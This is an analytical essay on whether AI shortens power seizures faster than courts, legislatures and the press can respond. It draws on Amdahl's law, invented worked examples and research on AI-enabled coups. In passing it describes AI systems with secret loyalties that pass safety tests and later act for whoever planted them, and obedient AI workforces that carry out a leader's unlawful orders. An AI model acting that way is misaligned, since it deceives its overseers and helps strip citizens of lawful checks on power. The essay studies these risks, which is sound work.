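# Whether AI speeds up institutional responses as much as power seizures

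## The two sides of the argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) could help a political leader or a small group take unlawful control of a state faster than in past attempts. It could also help courts, legislatures, journalists and opposition movements notice the attempt sooner and act against it. Researchers disagree about which side gains more speed. The difference matters because even a sound court ruling or vote may not reverse a takeover if it comes too late.

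Suppose that on a Friday evening a president secretly orders every government agency to ignore the legislature and take instructions only from the president's office. A reporter has to learn that the order exists and confirm that it is genuine. Lawyers have to find someone it harms, research the law and write a complaint. A judge has to read the papers, hear the government's side and rule. Meanwhile, the leaders of the legislature call members back for a vote, and the opposition parties argue over whether to call a strike. The officials who run the agencies then have to obey the judge rather than the president. Every responder must notice, prepare, decide and then find people willing to obey. The president also needs people to draft the order, pass it down and replace the officials who refuse it.

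### Definitions

A *power seizure* is an attempt to take or keep control of a state outside its lawful limits, by force or by misusing office. A *self-coup* is a power seizure in which a leader already in office disables the institutions meant to limit that office. The president in the invented case is attempting a self-coup.

Telling a power seizure from aggressive politics takes judgement. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, gives examples of illegitimate attempts to gain or keep power in the document that describes how it wants those models to behave. They include election fraud, coups, indefinitely postponing legally required elections, and disregarding court rulings. For less obvious cases, the document's tests are whether people widely recognise the process as fair, whether the power stays subject to checks such as elections and courts, and whether the actor works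 in the open. By these tests, a president who publicly issues a legally doubtful order, loses in court and complies has probably not attempted a power seizure. Such disputes are still useful evidence about speed because they show how long judges and legislators take to act.

An *institutional response* is action by courts, legislatures, the press or organised opposition to expose, stop or reverse a power seizure.

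*Obedient AI* is AI that reliably does what its controller orders, even when a human official might refuse. The essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* treats intelligence and obedience as independent, so a system could plan very complex tasks and still follow whatever instructions it receives. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, contrast obedient AI, which refuses instructions only in rare cases, with "ethical" AI, which acts on a richer view of what is good for its user and for society. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose a narrower alternative, in which designers build AI agents to obey human laws.

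A law-following AI should refuse to carry out the Friday order if the order is illegal. But MacAskill and Davidson describe a gap. A general planning a coup asks the AI to make a new regiment that is loyal to the general alone and capable of breaking the law. The AI complies if nobody has forbidden it to create lawless systems.

### The pessimistic argument

People who expect the seizer to gain more time reason roughly like this:

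1. AI shortens the preparation and the execution of a power seizure.
2. The slow steps of an institutional response are human steps, meaning steps that cannot finish until particular people decide, vote, meet or obey.
3. Institutions cannot shorten those steps without losing legitimacy, which is the acceptance of a decision as rightfully made and the reason officials and citizens comply with it.
4. Responders will have weaker AI than the seizer, or will get it later.

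The conclusion is that AI speeds up power seizures more than it speeds up institutional responses, and that some responses which would once have arrived in time will arrive too late.

The argument that AI would speed up power seizures starts from the number of people large projects need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours article by the researcher Rose Hadshar. The leader of such a project has to convince many people that it is at least acceptable, and AI workers would remove much of that task. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, gives a more everyday version of the argument. It points out that newly elected leaders struggle to impose their will on a large civil service, but an executive can easily change the instructions of an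 AI model that does the civil service's work. In the invented case, if models already process payments and permits at the agencies, the president's office can edit some instructions instead of having to win over thousands of clerks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is the fullest source on the slowness of human steps. They argue that faster technology leaves some processes at their old pace, which slows them relative to everything else. They ask the reader to imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everybody awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it. They also imagine all of history running ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide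 how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a one-day deadline would have pushed the American side towards a much riskier course.

Some institutional delay comes from fixed timetables rather than slow thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Faster data analysis would not have shortened the notice period.

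MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss technological upheaval in general, as does *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI that speeds up its own development. The paper raises the possibility that democratic procedures and legal frameworks lag behind, and that political elites gain a temporary spike in power, which they could use to capture institutions. Concluding that institutions would lose a race against the president requires the further assumption that the president escapes the delays that hold back everyone else.

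The premise about legitimacy supplies part of that addition. If the judge rules within a minute of receiving the complaint, without hearing the government's lawyers, the president has a respectable-sounding reason to disregard the ruling, and nervous officials have a reason to go along. The legislature could let AI systems vote on behalf of members who cannot get to the capital, but Schneier and Sanders expect many people to object to anything close to giving an AI a vote, even when the AI only helps citizens vote on more ballot questions. The president's order needs people or obedient AI to carry it out, but it doesn't need a hearing or a vote.

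Hadshar expects the best models to stay in the hands of companies and states while the public uses older or weaker ones. She notes that companies already use some models without releasing them. Schneier says in the interview *Rewiring Democracy* that a powerful person can use AI to dictate the rules of a society, while an ordinary ChatGPT user cannot, however good the next version is. Even if a reporter and a president had identical models, the president could apply AI to powers that the reporter lacks.

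The pessimist does not strictly need the premise of unequal access. If both sides had the same AI, it would still shorten the seizure, and the response would still have to wait for hearings and votes. Unequal access makes matters worse by slowing the parts of the response that AI could have sped up.

### Hadshar's version, and what she concedes

Hadshar, who works at the research organisation Forethought, put the argument in terms of speed on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In the interview, recorded on 18 December 2025, the host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, asked why the vast majority wouldn't win, given that almost nobody wants a tiny group to hold all the power and even most people who are powerful now don't want that.

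Hadshar replied that power-seeking is kept within bounds today by a subtle system of checks, which includes law, government, social norms and the ways people deal with each other. This system evolved over centuries to work at "human speeds and human capability levels". If somebody adds vast amounts of AI labour to it, she sees no guarantee that the checks will still work at AI speeds, though she does not predict that they must fail.

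She gave two reasons why the majority might fail to coordinate. The first is that change could happen too fast for existing institutions to keep up, which she thinks applies especially to abrupt power grabs. The second is that people may not understand what is happening, because events move fast, the powerful have better AI for making sense of them, and some of the powerful are hiding what they do. In the invented case, the judge and the legislature face the first problem, since they know about the order but cannot act quickly enough. The reporter faces the second and may never establish that the order exists.

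Qureshi then asked how much of this depends on a fast-moving world. Hadshar conceded that if change continued at its usual pace, she would expect human institutions to respond in time, but she does not find that scenario plausible. Even without an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a rapid loop, she expects technology to move much faster than it does today and people to have more trouble keeping track of it.

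The concession turns a general worry about institutions into a claim about rates of change, but it does not cover everything that worries her. She also described a head of state who has military AI systems trained to be personally loyal, and said this could happen in a slower world with many competing AI companies. That scenario goes wrong because the government has already started to slide away from democratic limits and the companies fail to agree to refuse. Courts and legislators might have months to object to such a programme and still not stop it.

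### The optimistic argument

The case on the other side also has four premises:

1. Much of the time that an institutional response takes goes on finding facts, doing research and drafting documents.
2. AI cuts that work.
3. The seizer also depends on people, who take time to persuade and may refuse.
4. Human decisions can be quick, and institutions can make some of them in advance.

If these hold, AI could speed up the response at least as much as the seizure, or if not, enough for the response to arrive in time.

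Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, make a general argument that isn't about coups in particular. They call AI "a power-enhancing technology" that makes the judges, legislators and government agencies who use it better able to shape the world. The US federal judge Kevin Newsom, for example, has used AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in statutes, and the French government built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. By the end of 2024, a fifth of state-level legislative staff in the United States reported using AI and another 40 percent were considering it. These figures don't show how much time was saved. The likely saving is easiest to see in small legislatures, where members have few staff and have long relied on lobbyists to help draft bills.

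Schneier and Sanders say AI will help people who want to centralise power as well as people who want to spread it. An optimist can infer that people trying to seize power won't be the only ones AI makes faster.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, describe a series of arms races in which each side adopts AI because the other has, and argue that any advantage is likely to be temporary. Brazil's courts, for example, began using AI to sort cases and then faced a growing number of cases that people had filed with AI help. A temporary advantage is less worrying when the contest lasts for years and the slower side can catch up. But a power seizure may have only one round, and a temporary advantage is enough if it lasts until the point of no return, after which even a lawful and correct response no longer reverses the seizure.

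Much of the support for the premise that people who seize power depend on others comes from writers who fear that it will stop being true. Anthropic notes that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed soldiers who follow orders, officials who implement policies and citizens who comply. The report *AI-enabled coups* makes the same point about dictators. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence to AI, notes that a government that antagonises its security forces too much risks being overthrown by them, or having them stand aside while someone else overthrows it. All three warn that AI could remove this dependence by doing the work itself.

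The Soviet coup of 1991 shows how much a power seizure can depend on soldiers' obedience. MacAskill and Davidson recount that the plotters ordered the special forces unit Alpha Group to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

Their refusal is also relevant to the premise about quick decisions, since it needed no hearing or vote. Formal bodies can also gain time by adopting standing rules, which are decided in advance and take effect when a stated condition is met. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on rebalancing power between states, companies, citizens and AI, proposes sunset clauses that automatically shut down AI systems brought in for an emergency. A president who wants to keep such a system running then has to get a renewal, so a deadlocked legislature no longer helps the president. MacAskill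 and Davidson similarly suggest that a broad coalition of powerful actors should agree in advance on how AI systems behave, ideally in a form that outsiders can verify. If the agreed behaviour includes refusing to help with coups, part of the response is in place before the Friday order goes out.

### Which premises turn on facts

Most of the disagreement is about facts. Evidence could in principle show how much AI shortens a power seizure, how much legal and legislative work it removes, who has the better models at a given time, and how many people someone seizing power still needs. That number may be small even without AI. Hadshar pointed out on the podcast that a single battalion has sometimes taken a country because the rest of the army believed the battalion had already won.

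Two of the premises are compatible, though they seem to conflict. The pessimist holds that the slow steps are human, and the optimist holds that research and drafting take much of the time. In a lawsuit, drafting could easily take three weeks and the wait for a hearing another three, in which case both are right. The two sides disagree about what share of the time each part takes, and about how much delay remains once AI has done the drafting.

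The premise that institutions cannot shorten human steps without losing legitimacy is harder to settle because it combines two questions. The first is whether officials and citizens would comply with a ruling reached in an hour, which experience could answer. The second is whether they should comply, which cannot be answered by measuring compliance. It depends on what a fair decision requires, for example how long the government should have to answer a complaint, or whether legislators must hear each other before they vote.

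The optimist's premise about quick and advance decisions runs into the same difficulty. A judge can sign an order in ten minutes, but the losing side may not have had a fair hearing. It is also unclear whether a vote taken five years ago by different members counts as the legislature's decision about this president. A language model could write a ruling on the Friday order in about a minute, but the law gives the decision to a judge. How long this human step takes therefore depends partly on what people are prepared to accept as a ruling.

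## How to compare the speed of two processes

Whether a response to a power seizure arrives in time depends on *tempo*, how quickly one side completes its steps compared with the other. A court that rules in two days is fast if the president needs a week to take control of the agencies, but slow if the president needs only an afternoon.

People who say that AI speeds up an institution can mean that it reduces latency or that it increases throughput. *Latency* is the time one case or decision takes from start to finish. *Throughput* is the number of cases or decisions an institution completes in a given period. An office with twenty investigators, each of whom spends a month on a case, closes twenty cases a month. If the office hires twenty more, its throughput doubles, but someone who reports a crime today still waits a month for the result. Latency matters most for the Friday order, because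 the president only has to act faster than the lawsuit over that one order.

Pessimists and optimists mostly disagree about the steps that depend on people. Both power seizures and institutional responses have these steps, such as getting a colonel to agree to move troops or getting a judge to sign a ruling.

### Amdahl's law

The usual way to work out how much a partial improvement helps comes from computing. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl argued that linking many processors together to share work would help less than some computer designers hoped. About 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, a task Amdahl called housekeeping. This work apparently had to be done in sequence, so extra processors couldn't share it. Amdahl thought designers might halve the housekeeping but were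 very unlikely to cut it to a third. Even if all the other work took no time, the machine would then run only five to seven times as fast.

Engineers now write the argument as a formula. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a process by a factor *s*, and everything else stays the same, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a process originally takes time 1, and AI makes a share *p* of it *s* times faster. That share now takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time, or 1/(1 − *p* + *p*/*s*). As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). However good the AI gets, the speed-up cannot exceed that limit unless somebody also shortens the rest of the process.

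*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, shows how little a much faster step can speed up a whole job. If engineers spend a fifth of their time generating designs, AI that does this twenty times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would make it only 1.25 times as fast. The paper uses this calculation to warn against extrapolating from one step to the whole job, but accepts that AI may still bring large productivity gains.

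Real processes often speed up less than Amdahl's law allows. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared how long a team of AI agents and a single agent took to complete a task. When most subtasks had to wait for earlier ones, adding agents saved almost no time. The speed-up was larger on tasks that were easy to divide, but still well below the law's limit.

### A worked example

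The figures in this example are invented. A response takes ten days: four to detect the seizure, three to prepare a case and three to decide it. The seizure also takes ten days, nine for staff work and one for getting people to agree. AI then makes every step ten times faster except the two that humans still do, deciding the case and getting people to agree.

The response now takes 0.4 + 0.3 + 3 = 3.7 days, and the seizure takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 days. In the formula, *p* is 0.7 for the response and 0.9 for the seizure, so the response becomes 2.7 times faster and the seizure about 5.3 times faster. Both processes took the same time before AI and both sides have the same AI, but the response has two more days of human steps.

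Giving the responders better AI would help them only a little. If their AI did its share of the work a hundred times faster instead of ten, the response would take 3.07 days instead of 3.7. The seizer could match the 3.7-day response with much worse AI, which sped up the staff work by only three and a third times. With these figures, unequal access to AI matters much less than the human steps do.

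Different figures can reverse the result. If the seizer spends six of the ten days winning people over, AI can shorten only the other four, and the seizure takes 6.4 days, almost three days longer than the response. The result also reverses if the seizure still takes 1.9 days but the responders adopt a standing rule that cuts their decision from three days to half a day. The response then takes 1.2 days.

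| Invented scenario | Response | Seizure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 days | 10 days |
| AI makes everything but the human steps ten times faster | 3.7 days | 1.9 days |
| The same, but the seizer needs six days to win people over | 3.7 days | 6.4 days |
| The same AI and the original seizure, but a standing rule cuts the decision to half a day | 1.2 days | 1.9 days |

When both sides start with the same total time and get the same AI, the side whose human steps take fewer days finishes first. In this example, the two sides finish at the same time if the seizer needs three days to win people over. So evidence about how many people a seizer has to persuade, and how long that takes, is as useful as evidence about how fast judges rule.

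The example also shows that shortening a human step becomes more valuable once AI has shortened everything else. The standing rule saves two and a half days with or without AI, which is a quarter of the original ten-day response but about two thirds of the 3.7-day response with AI.

### When the amount of work changes

Amdahl's formula assumes that the task stays the same size. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that this is almost never true outside academic research. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, researchers ran three engineering simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work had to be done in sequence. Amdahl's formula therefore gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the researchers reported more than a thousand.

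They achieved this by enlarging the simulations to fit the machine. People with a more powerful computer usually run a more detailed simulation in about the same time, and the sequential part hardly grows. Gustafson therefore thought it more realistic to hold the running time constant and measure how much more work the machine does.

This is closer to throughput than to latency. It helps responders who have a lot of similar work to do, such as a watchdog that could now read every agency's instructions instead of a sample. It helps the judge in the invented case much less, because the judge has only one order to rule on. A hundred times more legal research won't make that ruling come sooner, and may delay it if the judge has to read the results.

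In a lawsuit, the opponent can also create extra work. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, point out that legal outcomes often depend on doing better than the other side, so when both sides become more productive, each has to do more to get the same result. They compare this with the move to digital documents, when better search tools could have made evidence cheaper to find, but litigators used the surge in documents to drive up their opponents' costs. They acknowledge that there is limited evidence on how digitisation affected total costs. Still, government lawyers defending the Friday order would have a strong reason to send the other side large numbers of AI-written filings, and preparation in the worked example might then still take close to three days.

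AI can also create new human steps, because somebody has to check its output. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the logic of Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, with human judgement as the part that more agents cannot speed up. By its calculation, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a hundred steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80 percent or better, a person has to check the work every 22 steps.

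Both sides would have to do this checking, but it may be more awkward for the seizer, who wants few people to know the plan. If the nine days of staff work in the example needed an extra day of human checking, the seizure would take 2.9 days instead of 1.9, which is still faster than the response.

### Moving first

The worked example starts timing both processes at the same moment, which favors the responders. The seizer can choose to start on a Friday evening or in a week when the legislature is away, and can do much of the work before anyone else knows about the attempt.

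If all nine days of staff work happen in secret, the responders have only the last day to act, while the seizer gets people to agree. They need ten days without AI and 3.7 with it, so they're too late either way. AI still reduces the delay from nine days to 2.7, because it shortens their work but not the one day they can see.

But faster preparation also gives the plan less time to leak. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each day that somebody talks. The chance of a leak is then about 61 percent over nine days but only about 9 percent over 0.9 days, and it falls further if AI has replaced some of the staff who might have talked. Responders therefore lose most of their chance of an early warning, which could have been a week if a nine-day plan leaked on its second day. How much this matters depends on whether AI also helps journalists and officials spot traces of a plan that nobody has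 leaked.

### Parallel responses and queues

Several responders can work at once, and one success may be enough. A single list of steps doesn't show this advantage. While the judge considers the Friday order, legislators can call a vote and unions can prepare a strike. If each has a 30 percent chance of stopping the seizure in time, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 percent.

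The chances probably aren't independent, though. If nobody finds out about the order, all three responses fail. Some responses also depend on earlier ones, as when a union won't call a strike until a court has declared the order unlawful.

*Between Spark and Silicon* points out that steps in real work can overlap. The total time depends on the critical path (the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another), competition for resources and whether people are available. If the lawyers in the worked example begin preparing the case at the first rumour, the three days of preparation fall within the four days of detection, and the response takes seven days instead of ten. Once AI has made both steps ten times faster, the same overlap saves only about seven hours, shortening the response from 3.7 days to 3.4. Responders who rely on starting early and working in parallel would therefore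 gain less from it than they used to, unless they can run the human steps in parallel too.

When cases compete for the same resources, a throughput problem becomes a latency problem. Suppose an inspector can check ten reports of official misconduct a day and receives nine, so almost every report gets an answer within a day or so. Then AI makes reports easier to write, and eighteen arrive each day. The backlog grows by eight a day and reaches 240 reports after 30 days. A new report now waits 24 days, although the inspector works as fast as before. Courts face a similar risk if AI makes lawsuits cheaper to file. An institution can protect urgent cases by handling them first, but it has to recognise them, and someone trying to seize power could send in false alarms to make that harder.

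### The point of no return

A response succeeds only if it finishes while it can still reverse the seizure. This deadline may come before the seizer has completed every step, for example once the president has replaced the officials who would have enforced a ruling. It may also come afterward. If officials in the worked example would still obey a court for two days after the seizer had finished, the deadline would be 3.9 days, and the 3.7-day response would just meet it.

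Delay can decide an outcome even when nobody is trying to seize power. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, argues that courts are too slow for the pace of AI and that the delay is already shaping outcomes. That argument is about regulating technology, where a late ruling can usually still do some good, whereas a ruling that comes after a successful self-coup may do none.

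When a response has to meet a deadline, speeding up both sides equally can still change the balance between them. Suppose a court takes ten days to rule against a power seizure that becomes irreversible after twelve. If everything on both sides becomes five times faster, the ruling takes two days and the seizure becomes irreversible after 2.4. The ruling still comes first, but its margin has shrunk from two days to less than ten hours. Now suppose a snowstorm closes the courthouse for a day, a delay that AI doesn't shorten. The slower ruling would still arrive a day before the deadline, but the faster one would be too late.

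LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), a research agenda about the United States, starts from the hypothesis that further advances in AI will strengthen the executive branch at the expense of the other branches unless specific policies counteract this. One reason it gives is that presidents may rely more on emergency powers. The worked example describes another way this could happen even if every branch had the same AI. Because LawAI's claim is a hypothesis, it is not independent evidence that the executive would outpace the other branches.

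### Changing the process instead of speeding it up

All of these calculations treat the list of steps as fixed, which some researchers think is a mistake. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that people and organisations change more slowly than AI capabilities, and that this limits how fast society changes. But they object that people tend to stop thinking once they have found the bottleneck. For instance, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They would then ask whether testing on computers could replace some of the work, and whether regulators could organise the process differently.

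Curl and colleagues do both kinds of analysis for the law. They argue that AI can speed up legal work only as far as judges, lawyers and clients can keep up, unless society accepts less human involvement. That condition matters because they acknowledge that their belief in human involvement is a value judgement. They also discuss reforms that remove work from the process. For example, a judge can appoint a neutral expert, called a special master, to manage disputes over documents so that the parties don't have to file motion after motion. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* similarly argues that democracies can become faster through institutional reform without giving up their checks.

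Liang's model gives some idea of which redesigns would help most. It assumes that a task consists of many separate decisions and that people have to inspect the results. People have much less to specify when one high-level instruction settles many later decisions, and much less to inspect when a machine can check the results. A standing rule is a political version of such an instruction, since legislators settle a whole class of later decisions in one vote.

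The results also depend on what one counts as a human step. In the worked example, the judge might spend two of the three days reading the papers. If an AI summary made that reading ten times faster too, the response would take 1.9 days, the same as the seizure, and the judge would still make the decision. An argument that treats "the court's decision" as a single human step can therefore make the response look slower than it needs to be.

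The seizer can also redesign the process, without having to persuade anybody that the new one is fair. A president who expects the clerks to refuse can give their work to obedient AI instead. In the worked example, that would remove the one day of agreement, and the seizure would take 0.9 days. With no human step left, *p* equals 1 and the formula no longer limits how much faster the seizure can get.

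## How AI could shorten a power seizure

A leader attempting a self-coup has so far needed many other people. Soldiers hold buildings and make arrests, officials stop payments and pass on instructions, and technicians keep phones and computers working. Each of them has to hear about the plan, or receive an order that reveals it, and can then refuse, stall or call a reporter.

The need for other people's cooperation makes power seizures slow, risky or both. A leader who recruits widely beforehand gives many people a chance to leak the plan, while one who confides in only a few has to send everyone else their orders on the day and hope they obey. The Soviet coup plotters of 1991 took the second risk, and Alpha Group refused its orders.

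Officials who don't refuse an order outright can still delay it. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) describes civil servants who carry out directives slowly, misread guidance or don't know what the president wants. He quotes Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and find that nothing happened. LawAI points out that US law protects officials from being punished at work for refusing to break the law, and that those who obey an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. It also credits conscientious employees and officers with exposing the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib.

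### AI workforces loyal to one leader

In *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for human cooperation in a power seizure. Even a dictator currently needs soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads some power through society. The leaders of a government or an army could replace those people with AI systems loyal to them personally.

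Davidson and his co-authors worry most about the military. Armies have good reasons to be careful with weapons that act without a human, but competition between countries could push them to adopt such weapons before the safeguards are ready. A head of state could then press for systems that put the leader's commands above the law. They also describe a slower route that needs no robot soldiers, in which loyal AI in civilian agencies helps a leader watch and censor opponents and gradually weaken the other branches until a self-coup becomes possible. Replacing workers with AI would also weaken the threat of a strike. The report also discusses small groups with exclusive access to the best AI, and systems with secret loyalties, which pass their safety tests and later act for whoever planted the loyalty.

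This argument is mainly about whether a coup is possible. It bears only indirectly on how long one takes, because a leader who doesn't need anyone's agreement can act without spending days seeking it.

The leader still needs people to put the loyal AI in place. Legislators fund the systems, engineers build and test them, and officers agree to rely on them. But these people only have to agree to automation, which they may want for good reasons such as saving money or soldiers' lives. Many of the steps that need people therefore happen earlier, when nobody has an obvious reason to refuse. A government can't easily hide the purchase of an automated army, so responders may have years of warning, but the purchase will look like ordinary modernisation.

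Davidson studied how quickly AI might improve before he turned to AI-enabled coups (Filan, 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). The coups report is also about future AI. It considers systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks that matter for taking power, such as strategic planning and weapons development, which the systems of April 2025 could not do.

Since then, AI models have changed faster than governments. In October 2025, Rozenshtein expected AI to produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest, and it was doing so within about a year. Yet LawAI wrote in May 2026 that AI had still not fundamentally transformed the US executive branch, perhaps because of the technology's limits or bureaucratic inertia. No country has an army made up mostly of machines. The claim about loyal workforces is still a forecast about what governments will choose to install.

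### Rozenshtein on the limits of earlier presidents

Rozenshtein's lecture, which is about presidential power in general rather than coups, argues that technology has repeatedly extended what US presidents can do. Lincoln used the telegraph to command armies, and Roosevelt used radio to address the public. Each time, human limits still held the president back. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees in some 400 agencies, or form a view on more than perhaps 30 major issues, so everything else goes to middle managers who have their own views.

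Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove that limit. Engineers could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies could then run every memo past it. The president would in effect have an opinion on every wetlands permit and organic labeling rule without having thought about any of them. Rozenshtein adds four ways AI could widen the powers a president controls like this: more frequent emergencies, enforcement of every minor violation, mass propaganda, and secret security operations that outsiders can't follow.

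His example of a security operation deals most directly with speed. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign military's AI probes the US electrical grid. An American system detects it, chooses a counterattack and disrupts the foreign networks within three minutes. The president finds out at breakfast, and congressional leaders later learn of it from CNN.

The hypothetical system can act in three minutes only because people authorised it in advance. The executive has adopted something like a standing rule of its own, without needing a vote in the legislature. This also has a drawback for the leader, because the president had no part in the decision to act either. Someone attempting a self-coup might not want machines to start arresting people based on an inference about what the president wants. Checking the planned arrests first would use up some of the time saved.

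Rozenshtein says that all of this could be done with today's tools or those of the next few years, and that most of it fits within current constitutional doctrine. If he is right about the law, a president could put in place much of what a self-coup requires without doing anything a court would stop, and responders might have no grounds to sue until the last step.

Rozenshtein's scenarios, though, are hypothetical accounts of what a president might do. LawAI's research agenda repeats the main points and adds that AI acting at superhuman speed could leave courts no time to halt an unlawful action. Rozenshtein co-wrote the agenda with two others, so the agreement between the two works is weak evidence.

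### What the Project Maven figure shows

Rozenshtein divides the work AI can already do for a government into collecting data, analysing it and acting on the results. His example of collection is a facial recognition company with more than 60 billion images. For analysis, a financial regulator's algorithms go through 600 billion transactions a day. For action, US government systems automatically block more than a billion suspicious network connection requests a year.

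In his lecture, Rozenshtein says that 20 people using AI in Project Maven, a US military AI programme, can now do work that used to take 2,000. If a hundredth of the staff can do the same work, someone seizing power needs far fewer accomplices.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard the Iraq war cell as the most efficient in US military history. Maven combines data from satellites and other sensors, highlights possible military targets and passes requests to strike them up the chain of command.

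The figure is accurate, but it measures staffing. The smaller cell matched the larger one's performance, but Probasco doesn't say it worked a hundred times faster. The Corps developed the system through exercises, while the older cell had worked in a war. The figure also covers only one military task, so it doesn't show that 20 people could now do the work of any 2,000 officials.

A smaller staff could help protect a power seizure by making the plot much easier to keep secret, even if it doesn't make the seizure any faster. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it. With 2,000 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 86 percent, and with 20 it is about 2 percent.

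In the system Probasco describes, people still choose the targets and approve the strikes, but they may have little time to do it. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to hit and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 had to make them all, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Rozenshtein worries more generally that a requirement to keep a human involved could turn into rubber-stamping. Human approval would then cause little delay and give people little chance to object.

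Maven took years and many people to develop. The Pentagon set up the team behind it in 2017, at least 21 companies worked on the 18th Airborne's version, and soldiers had to call in developers when changes in the weather made the algorithms perform worse. The Pentagon did not decide to make the system a formal, permanent programme until 2026, according to CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). A leader who wanted a loyal automated force could not build one quickly, but could start using one much sooner if others had built it before the leader took office.

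### Faster paperwork in 2025 and 2026

Outside the military, some of the best-documented cases come from the US federal government, where the second Trump administration has pushed agencies to adopt AI quickly. None of these cases is a power seizure, but they show how much time AI saves officials who are in a hurry, and what goes wrong.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to write regulations. Complex rules can take months or years to write, but the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He told colleagues, according to meeting notes, that they wanted "good enough" rules, and he said that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

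These figures are targets rather than measurements, but even if the department met them, generating the text would take only 20 minutes, about one two-thousandth of the 30 days. Nearly all the time would go on something else. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. By Amdahl's law, that would make the process at most five to ten times faster, so a rule that used to take a year would still take at least five to ten weeks. One employee recalled that the sample document shown there also seemed to be missing the actual text of the regulation. The department had nevertheless used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it.

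Agencies are also trying to save time on public comments, which they usually have to invite and consider before they finalize a rule. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Former officials warn that courts may overturn the resulting rules, because the law requires agencies to give reasoned decisions and people generally can't tell how an AI system reached its conclusion. Even if an agency saves a month on comments, a court challenge could delay the rule by much longer.

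The nuclear regulator comes closest to reporting an actual time saving. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening reviews of licence applications. The saving is months, according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. The claim comes from the agency itself, but it describes current reviews rather than plans. It also suggests that AI can speed up careful work as well as hurried work, which should encourage people who hope it will speed up courts and watchdogs.

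The administration has also sought to undo regulations faster. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk championed, proposed using a language model to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The Treasury has reported a tool that selects rules to rescind and drafts the documents to rescind them, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

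The humanities grants case shows more clearly what takes time. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities sent notices ending more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. A DOGE employee had helped select them by giving ChatGPT short project descriptions and asking whether each project related at all to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), according to the court opinion excerpted in Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*. He testified that he hadn't defined DEI for ChatGPT and didn't know how it interpreted the term, the Miami Herald reported. ChatGPT labelled an anthology of short fiction by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI.

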